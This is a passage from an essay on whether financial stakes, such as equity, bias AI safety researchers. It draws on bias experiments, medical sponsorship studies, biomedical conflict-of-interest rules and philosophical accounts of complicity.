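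The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9. Others got $3 plus 50 cents for each $1 million the price moved in their client's favour, and a third group got $3 plus whatever the client chose to award afterwards, up to $10. The schemes did not significantly affect the private valuations, but this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents and the sums were tiny. The agents who hoped for future business did behave differently in public. Only 17% of them endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and two thirds of the revisions they suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour.

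In the third experiment every agent received a flat $9, so none could gain by favouring the client. The sellers' agents still gave an average private valuation of $16.5 million and the buyers' agents $11.3 million. Agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than those who had never met them. The agents were also overconfident, since 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation but only 25% were.

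Working for one side was therefore enough to bias people who had nothing to gain from it. This lends some support to the view of the Anthropic employee who blamed his surroundings more than his equity.

### The bias blind spot

People see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight well-documented biases, described in neutral language. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. One of the eight biases was the tendency to let self-interest affect one's view of the greater good, which most concerns critics of equity pay.

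Stanford students may well be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85. This gap was smaller than the earlier one and significant for only four of the eight biases, not including self-interest. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found the same general pattern. Preregistered experiments with nearly a thousand participants have since found the same asymmetry.

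If anything, the students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates for procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues think this is because people eventually notice these failings. People know when they have put off an essay, but they can read a test result too generously without realizing it. In the larger experiments, however, people rated themselves somewhat better than others on such failings too, so part of the blind spot is probably ordinary vanity.

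Telling people about a bias does not make them recognize it in themselves. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves above average read how that bias could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. Doctors show the same pattern where money is involved. For *Of Principles and Pens*, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) asked trainee doctors about gifts and promotions from drug companies. Of the trainees, 61% said such promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

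These surveys support the objection, made by a reader in a comment on Carlsmith's post, that people can fail to notice how money influences them. The surveys didn't measure whether any particular person was biased, so someone who claims to be less biased than average may be right, although this can't be true of most people.

### Does money go with findings in medicine?

Medical researchers have examined thousands of trials to see whether the funding source predicts the result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the largest summary, produced for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34%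 more often. Their conclusions also agreed less well with their results.

Sponsors are companies, but the concern about safety staff is mainly about individuals. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) examined 195 drug trials. In 132 of them, at least one lead investigator had a financial tie to the drug industry, such as consulting payments, speaking fees or shares. Of the trials with such ties, 78% had positive results, compared with 52% of those without. After adjusting for who funded each trial, Ahn and colleagues found that the odds of a positive result were about 3.6 times as high when a tie existed.

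The pattern extends beyond drug trials. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2007 analysis of nutrition research in which fully industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely as independent ones to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) examined treatment guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews, which consist largely of expert judgment. Authors with financial conflicts made favourable recommendations about 26% more often. The estimate for each type of document was too imprecise to be convincing on its own, but together the estimates pointed in the same direction. These documents are probably the closest medical equivalent of a report on whether an AI model is safe to release.

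Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, note that even small favours create an urge to reciprocate, although doctors assume otherwise. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) compared American doctors' prescriptions with the meals that drug companies had bought them, which usually cost less than $20. Doctors who had accepted a single meal linked to a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its rivals. The odds were 18% higher for one cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for one antidepressant. These figures don't show that the meals caused the prescriptions, since sales representatives presumably prefer to buy meals for doctors who already like the drug.

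### The sceptics' case

Thomas Stossel, a haematologist at Harvard, argued in *Pharmaphobia* (2015) that critics of industry had built elaborate rules on very little evidence of harm and had overlooked the treatments that doctors and companies had produced together. Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who writes for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued more cautiously in *Understanding Bias* (2015) that a correlation between payments and behaviour doesn't prove that payments biased anyone. She added that even if a company's visit changes what a doctor prescribes, the doctor may have learned something useful from it, and that the effect on patients is what ultimately matters.

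Selection could explain much of the correlation. Large trials are expensive, so companies have reason to fund only drugs that did well in earlier tests, while a university may test an old drug for a new purpose without such results. If so, company trials would succeed more often even if everyone who ran them were impartial. Selection also complicates the evidence on personal ties. A company will want to consult the investigators who know most about its promising drugs, and it may hire some of them because their trials went well.

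The sceptics can also point out that company trials are often well run. Lundh and colleagues found that these trials were no worse than others on standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

The best reply to the argument from selection comes from trials that compare two companies' drugs directly. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's product in 90% of those with a company sponsor. Their title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes a circle of results that can't all be right. Heres and colleagues found more likely explanations in the doses, the choice of patients and the way the papers reported their findings.

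Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same sets of psychiatric drugs against one another but had different sponsors. A drug looked 36% more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, their quality can't explain the gap. Oostrom attributes much of it to unfavourable trials that companies never published.

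Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) showed how many unfavorable drug trials can be missing from journals or misreported in them. They obtained US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 antidepressant trials, 38 of which the FDA considered positive. Journals published all but one of the positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

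Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) addressed the problem of targeting in gifts to doctors by following the same doctors over time. The doctors showed no unusual trend in prescribing the drug before a payment, but they prescribed more of it in the months afterwards. They also moved towards slightly less effective drugs, though the difference was probably too small to matter to patients.

Selection therefore isn't a complete explanation, though it may well account for part of the raw difference that Lundh and colleagues measured. Rosenbaum's question about patients remains open, since a payment can change a doctor's behaviour without doing much harm. The point about well-run trials also still holds, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because running a trial carefully won't remove any bias in the choice of what to test and what to publish.

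The sceptics' objection is strongest against the study by Ahn and colleagues, which bears most directly on individual researchers, because it doesn't show whether ties led to positive results or the reverse. The stronger studies of sponsorship also don't settle whether a stake changes what a person sincerely believes, since a company could deliberately suppress bad trials without anyone deceiving themselves. On that question, the laboratory experiments are still better evidence than the medical studies.

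### What carries over to AI safety

Motivated reasoning should also affect AI safety research, because it requires ambiguous evidence and a preferred answer, and a safety researcher who has to decide whether a strange test result is alarming has both. The finding about sponsors should also apply to AI, since a developer that chooses which tests to run and which results to publish can mislead readers even if its researchers report every published test correctly. These arguments do not establish how large either effect is in AI.

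Few medical studies separate the effect of owning shares from that of other financial ties. Of the 397 lead investigators in the study by Ahn and colleagues, 39% had received consulting payments and only 10% owned shares, and the main result combines all such ties. Nobody has measured the difference well, but incentives give some reason to expect shares to bias judgment more than fees do. A shareholder loses money as soon as bad news lowers the share price, while a consultant keeps the fee whatever the trial finds, though a bad result may lose her the next contract.

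The sums also differ greatly, since a $10 million shareholding would buy half a million of the meals that DeJong and colleagues studied. The experiments don't establish how bias grows with the size of a stake, or whether it levels off. Moore and colleagues suggest that obvious payment could distort private beliefs less than loyalty does, because people who take a side for money know why they did it and don't need to persuade themselves that the side is right. A researcher who knows she has $10 million at stake might try especially hard to be fair, but the bias blind spot gives reason to doubt that this would be enough.

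Nobody has yet repeated Ahn and colleagues' study of drug trials for AI safety research, and the records needed to do so are poor. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 papers from the main machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Between 15% and 20% of the papers with only academic authors thanked a company in their acknowledgements. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because a regulator had a full list of trials, but outsiders have no such list of the safety tests that AI developers have run.

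Simply comparing employees with outsiders would run into the selection problem that sceptics raise, since people who think AI development is reckless are presumably less likely to join a developer. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a better design, comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. Random assignment would be better still. A field experiment in India changed who paid environmental auditors, but AI developers seem unlikely to hand out shares at random.

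The most important difference is that judgments about AI risk often cannot be checked against a later fact. The experimenters knew what the judge had awarded, and a drug trial ends with a count of patients who recovered. Someone else can also rerun a fixed set of tests on an AI model, but there is no such check for an estimate of the chance of a serious accident. The shareholder in the earlier example put a 2% chance of an accident at 0.5%. If the developer releases the model and nothing happens, that outcome had a probability of 98% under the fair estimate and 99.5% under hers, so it is barely evidence for either one.

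Even a hundred comparable releases without an accident would not settle which estimate is right. The probability of such a run is 13% on the fair estimate and 61% on the shareholder's, so it would favour hers by less than five to one, and no developer releases a hundred comparable models. The shareholder could therefore be wrong by a factor of four for an entire career without finding out. Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would correct biased judgment even in people who repeatedly went to court and received verdicts, because it is easier to blame an unfair judge than one's own judgment.

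## What biomedical conflict-of-interest rules achieved

People with a financial stake seldom notice their own bias, and experience does little to correct it, so medicine has turned to rules. Some rules only require doctors and researchers to report their financial interests. Others take decisions away from them, forbid the interests, or change how studies are run to limit the effect of bias. Most evaluations of these rules count payments, prescriptions or votes, and very few measure whether anyone's judgment became more accurate.

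### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly break down ammonia, and diet and drugs kept it under control. In 1999, just after turning 18, he volunteered for a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that this was a phase 1 trial, meant mainly to find the right dose, so he could expect little benefit and took part to help others. On 13 September, the researchers injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

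The researchers had not told Gelsinger that three monkeys had died after similar injections, according to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*. They also had not told him the extent of their financial interests. James Wilson, who led the research programme, had founded its sponsor, Genovo. According to *Legal liabilities in research*, the lawsuit that followed alleged that the university was to receive a stake in Genovo and that several of the physicians also had substantial equity interests connected with the work. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the undisclosed interests made anyone liable or invalidated Gelsinger's consent.

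*Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* blames the commercial tie for the team's failure to report adverse effects to the FDA. That is possible, but researchers without shares also underestimate risks, and the settlement did not resolve the question. The case is clearer evidence that concealment damages trust. Gelsinger's father wrote in 2001 that "All research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system", a line that opens *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust*.

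Since 1995, federal rules had required researchers with federal grants to tell their university about related income above $10,000 a year or ownership above 5% of a company, and required the university to deal with any conflict. This arrangement works poorly when the university expects shares in the same company. After Gelsinger's death, the Association of American Medical Colleges adopted a stricter policy. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes it as a presumption that nobody with a financial tie to a trial's sponsor should lead the trial, with exceptions when the benefits of the research outweigh the risks of the conflict. Stricter federal rules came in 2005, 2010 and 2011, partly in response to other scandals.

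### Disclosure

Disclosing a financial interest does not remove it or change who makes the decision. Disclosure can work by warning the audience, who may then discount what they hear, or by making people too embarrassed to take the money.

The largest experiment with disclosure in medicine is the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, which makes drug and device companies report what they give to American doctors and hospitals. Reporting began in August 2013, and the government has published the results on its Open Payments website since September 2014 (*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*). Companies must report even small payments, with a threshold of $10 for an individual payment or $100 in total over a year (*Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*).

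Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Act II of the Sunshine Act*, argued that publishing payments would reduce companies' influence only if patients or others penalised doctors for accepting them, which patients could seldom do. A patient would presumably have to know about the disclosure website, look up the doctor, work out whether a $3,000 consulting fee had affected a prescription, and have another doctor to go to. She also predicted that companies would shift their attention to prescribers the law did not cover.

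The national disclosure law has changed the payments somewhat. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* studied its effect using a 2007 legal settlement that had already forced makers of hip and knee implants to publish their payments to orthopaedic surgeons. The national law was associated with a larger number of general payments, mainly for food and drink, but a lower median value, and made no detectable difference to research funding. The study presents this as encouraging. However, doctors who accept even one cheap meal tend to prescribe more of the sponsor's drug, so it isn't clear that more meals of lower value mean less influence.

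The evidence on prescribing is weaker still. Studies of the law's introduction found that doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs afterwards, but only for certain types of drug and in certain areas. In 2021 the law was extended to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, a national study, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) compared about 440,000 of these clinicians with about 810,000 doctors, who were already covered. They estimated that the expansion raised the share of generic drugs in the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, or about two prescriptions in every thousand, which they judged too small to matter clinically.

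Even that small effect appears only after Nadeem and colleagues adjust for differences between individual clinicians, in their patients and in the two groups' earlier trends. Before adjustment, the generic share rose more among doctors (from 82.68% to 85.26%) than among the newly covered clinicians (from 85.00% to 87.27%). Generic drugs already made up most prescriptions before the change, which left less room for improvement. The study does not rule out a larger effect on the clinicians who received the most money.

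In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients of doctors who had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients received a letter about these payments before their appointment. The letters increased patients' knowledge of their doctors' finances but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or the hospital, whether they stressed the risks of such ties or the benefits. The patients may have had good reason to trust their doctors anyway, but the letters apparently failed if they were meant to make patients allow for possible bias.

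Disclosure has a stronger effect when the audience is doctors. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* discusses a 2012 randomised study in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary disclosed industry funding, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. A reader who knows only that a financial interest exists can't tell how much to discount the findings, so disclosure may also make people disbelieve accurate ones.

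### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins (Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title reports the experiment in full). The 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

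In one version the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, but the estimators learned this in only one of those two. Advisers also recorded private estimates and received a bonus if these were accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
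| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, too little to offset the increase. They made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more. The drop in estimators' earnings was borderline statistically significant.

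Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about exaggerating once the audience knows about the conflict, an effect called moral licensing. The audience also finds it hard to ignore a number after hearing it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion's author wanted an artificially high or low answer did not significantly reduce its influence.

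One flaw in the coin experiment was that participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was within two cents of the true average, although individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was larger. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out any disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate, but disclosure still had similar effects on earnings.

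Disclosure may also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) cites experiments by Sunita Sah and others in which people worried that rejecting advice after a disclosure would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide out of the adviser's sight.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure can improve advice when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. They first confirmed that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more when the conflict is unavoidable, using 97 pairs of people and a grid of dots. Advisers who knew how many dots were filled in overstated the number by an average of 29 when their conflict stayed hidden and 92 when they had to disclose it. A new group of advisers could then choose between pay that rewarded an accurate guess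 and pay that rewarded a high one. Without disclosure, 63% chose the pay that rewarded a high guess, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

Most advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave an ethical reason, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, as long as the audience learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help with a safety researcher who can turn down equity than with one whose employer pays only in equity.

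Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers build up a reputation, when the audience can punish bad advice, or when advisers follow a strong norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, and feedback often exposed anyone whose advice fell outside it. In another, the system automatically fined a bad adviser whenever the investor requested it. By contrast, a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug in an uncertain case can plausibly claim to believe in it, and often the belief is sincere.

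Their objection is reasonable, but it also applies in part to the original experiment. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested values $7.10 above their private estimates, which were almost the same as when the conflict was hidden, so most of the added exaggeration was apparently deliberate. The coin-jar experiment is good evidence that disclosure can make people less scrupulous, but much weaker evidence that it increases self-deception, which Cain and Banker consider the more common problem in medicine.

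The result doesn't rest entirely on the original group's work, however. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Outsiders can rarely check an estimate of AI risk, so a safety researcher who discloses a stake and then plays down a danger is unlikely to damage her reputation.

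### Management and recusal

When a conflict of interest is managed, someone other than the person with the interest decides what to do about it. A university can tell a researcher to sell shares, appoint an independent monitor, or give the analysis to someone else. In 2011 the US Public Health Service, whose agencies fund most federal medical research, tightened its rules for universities and lowered the threshold for a significant financial interest from $10,000 to $5,000. According to International Business Times' *National Institutes of Health revises conflict of interest rules*, universities had mainly confirmed that they had dealt with a conflict, but now had to report how much the interest was worth, why it was a conflict, and how it might affect the research.

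Nobody appears to have measured whether the 2011 rule made research findings more reliable. Its effect depends on how closely each university reviews its researchers' financial interests, and universities are uneven in how they handle a related area, consulting contracts. *Beyond financial conflicts of interest* reports interviews with administrators at 118 American schools of medicine and public health. Only 36% of the schools required staff to submit at least some of their consulting contracts for review, although roughly a third of life-science academics do consulting work. Financial stakes in medicine are also usually small, as the $5,000 threshold reflects, whereas a safety researcher with $10 million in a developer's shares holds 2,000 times that amount.

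Recusal removes the person from the decision. The best evidence on what it would change comes from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. The agency usually follows their recommendations, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, though it consulted them less often over the 2010s. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial tie to an affected company. Members stepped aside in only about 1% of cases. The agency automatically excluded people with more than $100,000, or 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company, but it could allow smaller stakes.

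Lurie and colleagues then recalculated the votes without the people who had ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8, and no different at 4. The majority did not change sides at any meeting. Voters with any tie were about 10% more likely to favour the drug. Surprisingly, this came from people with ties to competitors, and ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect. But the estimate for ties to the maker rested on only 11 usable meetings, and was compatible with anything from a large bias against the maker to a large bias in its favour.

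Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) later analysed a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes from 379 meetings over 15 years. It separated members tied only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members tied only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had 4.97 times the odds. If 60% of members without ties voted for a drug, these odds would imply support from about 69% of the first group and 88% of the second. Members tied to both the maker and its competitors showed no significant bias.

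The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that committee members who owned part of a drug's maker, and of no other company, were biased towards that maker. This is some of the most direct evidence in medicine on how shareholding affects expert judgment. It may overstate the effect of money, since companies presumably invite people who already like their drugs onto their advisory boards. The finding suggests that someone whose only AI holding is in one developer is a greater concern than someone with similar stakes in several.

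The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pham-Kanter showed that members with some kinds of financial ties vote differently, while Lurie and colleagues showed that excluding the votes of members with ties rarely changes the outcome, because most results are not close. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports another analysis that found little practical effect on outcomes. One exception was a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied. People who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without ties. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

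A typical FDA panel had about a dozen voters, most of them without financial ties, so one biased vote had limited effect. That protection disappears when two or three employees with equity decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

Recusal can also remove expertise that a panel needs. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug that no cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. But seven of the 16 committees kept conflict rates at or below 20%, which suggests the agency could often find qualified people without ties if it tried.

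Rules about personal payments also miss money that reaches a panel member through an organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) studied the members who represent patients and the public on these committees. At 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy group that received drug-company funding, and at 11% the group had money from the maker of the drug under review. The agency can permit such ties through a type of waiver, which it grants at 27% of meetings and has never published. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. A rule on AI evaluators that covered only shares and fees would have the same gap if the evaluators' employers relied on donations from AI developers or the developers' staff.

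### Bans

In 2005, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, introduced unusually strict ethics rules after news stories alleged that hundreds of its scientists were consulting for or owned shares in companies that might benefit from its work. Science News' *NIH tightens its ethics rules* reports that staff could no longer do outside work, even unpaid, for any organisation with a financial interest in the agency's activities. Staff in key positions and their immediate families had to sell their shares in biomedical companies. The director, Elias Zerhouni, said that some outside work served the public but that NIH first needed better oversight.

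Many scientists objected. *Stricter Bans on Certain Extracurricular Activities Could Have Impact on Industry* (Dutton, 2005) reported that staff had begun calling recruiters within a week. An assembly representing NIH's scientists accepted the need for rules but thought these rules went too far, according to *NIH’s new ethics reform stirs up trouble in house*. NIH later relaxed the ban on shares, letting senior employees keep up to $15,000 in any one affected organisation (*The challenge for NIH ethics policies*).

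The ban reduced scientists' ties to industry. About 70% of 900 NIH scientists replied to a survey in late 2008 and early 2009. The share with any industry relationship had fallen from 52% to 33% since the rules took effect. Consulting had fallen from 33% to 8%, and membership of companies' scientific advisory boards from 32% to 16%. The scientists published as much as before, about 5.3 articles a year each. Still, 80% thought the rules were too restrictive, and 77% believed they hindered the agency's mission. Only 45% thought the rules had improved public trust.

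The scientists reported these figures themselves, and there was no comparison group. The survey left out anyone who had already quit because of the rules, so it can't show how much the rules harmed recruitment or retention. Stable publication rates are reassuring, but NIH could still have lost a few exceptional people. The survey also didn't test whether the remaining scientists made less biased decisions. The ban was easier for NIH than it would be for an AI developer, because NIH scientists earn a government salary and had no shares in their employer to give up.

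Some teaching hospitals have banned or restricted visits by drug companies' sales representatives. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* cites a review of three observational studies of such limits. Doctors prescribed more generic, unpromoted or recommended first-choice drugs after the limits took effect. Hospitals that adopt limits may also differ from others in other ways, but the finding is consistent with a larger review in which 38 of 51 studies linked exposure to companies' information with more prescribing.

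In *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies*, 70% of the academics who replied were satisfied with their institution's limits on visits from sales representatives, compared with 85% for its disclosure rules. A hospital can limit these visits without reducing anyone's pay. The studies did not establish whether patients became healthier.

### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration requires researchers to publicly name a trial's primary outcome, the single measure that will decide whether the treatment worked, before the trial begins. It leaves every financial interest in place. Suppose a team measures heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and deaths, and only blood pressure improves. Without registration, the team can present the trial as a successful test of a blood-pressure treatment. If it registered heart attacks as the primary outcome, readers can see that the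 treatment failed. A 1997 law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and many leading journals later made registration a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

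Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials were not more likely to compare new drugs with effective rivals. Companies also remained involved, contributing money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and every later paper with a disclosure section listed at least one author who consulted for a company. Most tellingly, 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have looked successful, not far from the earlier rate.

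The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin warn against reading it that way. Fifty-five trials is a small sample, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes an additional benefit harder to show, and NIH became more directly involved in designing the trials. The sample also excludes purely commercial trials, whose results still tend to favour their sponsors. Registration limits what a company can choose to report, but the company still chooses what to study, and it can register a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's.

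A similar rule for AI models would require a developer to publish its safety tests, and the scores that count as a failure, before anyone runs them. If the researcher who reread only the answers marked as harmful had committed in advance to rereading either all 200 or none, her hopes would have affected the score less. Such a rule would do little to limit bias in a final judgment that no test can settle.

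### The remedies compared

No study has tested all of these remedies on the same kind of decision, so their effects can't be compared directly. For instance, a drop in consulting after a ban shows that people obeyed the ban, but not that their decisions improved.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Strength of evidence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public disclosure of payments | Generic prescribing up 0.23 points after the 2021 expansion; patients better informed but no less trusting. Effect on patients' health unmeasured | Good for prescribing and trust: a large national comparison and a randomised experiment | Reporting work; advice sometimes became worse in the laboratory |
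| Disclosure when people can refuse the interest | Share accepting a conflict fell from 63% to 33%; advice became more accurate | Moderate: randomised experiments with small sums | Advisers who refused earned less |
| Management by universities | Effect on findings unmeasured | None on results | Review work; cost unmeasured |
| Recusal from FDA panels | Excluding members with ties would have reversed no majority in 2001–2004. Effect on the quality of decisions unmeasured | Moderate: real votes, but people with ties may differ in other ways | Loss of some experts |
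| Ban on outside work and large shareholdings | Consulting at NIH fell from 33% to 8%. Effect on bias unmeasured | Weak to moderate: scientists' own reports, no comparison group | 80% found the rules too restrictive; departures not counted |
| Limits on sales visits | More generic or first-choice prescribing. Effect on patients' health unmeasured | Weak to moderate: three observational studies | Some academics dissatisfied |
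| Registration of trials | Positive results fell from 57% to 8% | Moderate: a large change, but few trials and other changes at the same time | Less freedom to change the main outcome; cost unmeasured |

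## When a stake makes someone complicit

The rules from medicine are meant to keep judgment accurate, so they do not address complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers call that wrong the "principal wrong."

Owning shares in a company connects a person to it in a different way than working for it does. Whether a stake makes someone complicit therefore depends on what kind of connection complicity requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

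### What ties a person to someone else's wrong

The oldest systematic answer comes from Catholic moral theology, where Alphonsus Liguori gave it a classic form in the eighteenth century. Formal cooperation, which this tradition always forbids, means helping a wrongdoer while intending the wrong. Material cooperation means helping without intending the wrong, as when a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a customer who may be a burglar. It can be permissible if the helper has a good enough reason, and the reason must be stronger when the help is closer to the wrong or harder to get elsewhere.

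By this standard, a safety researcher who hopes to prevent disasters cooperates materially at most, and the question is whether her reason for cooperating is good enough. Owning equity changes this only slightly, because it gives her a reason to want a release to make money, which she can want without wanting any harm it causes.

In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, starts from people with looser ties to a wrong. One owns stock in a company that does business in a country that jails political dissenters. Another helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. Kutz bases accountability in such cases on his Complicity Principle, under which anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference" that person makes. Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes the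 principle in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*.

One of Kutz's examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that a crew member could truthfully say his own bombs had not changed the number of dead. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, the crew member still has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and that connection calls for regret and self-scrutiny.

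Someone can participate in a group's action, in Kutz's sense, without wanting the group to succeed. Magdalena Smith (2014) notes in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* that an employee who cares only about her job and salary can still take part in what her company does. Kutz discusses Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university lab takes Defense Department money to develop technology that will probably go into weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she can't plausibly pretend otherwise.

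Pauer-Studer objects that some people keep up such pretences without difficulty. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation that defines it. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS, who she thinks could not coherently see himself as a blameless professional there. AI companies are nothing like the SS, but the question is useful for a researcher who says she only works on safety. Her description is coherent if a bad test result can stop a release, but not if managers release models whatever she finds.

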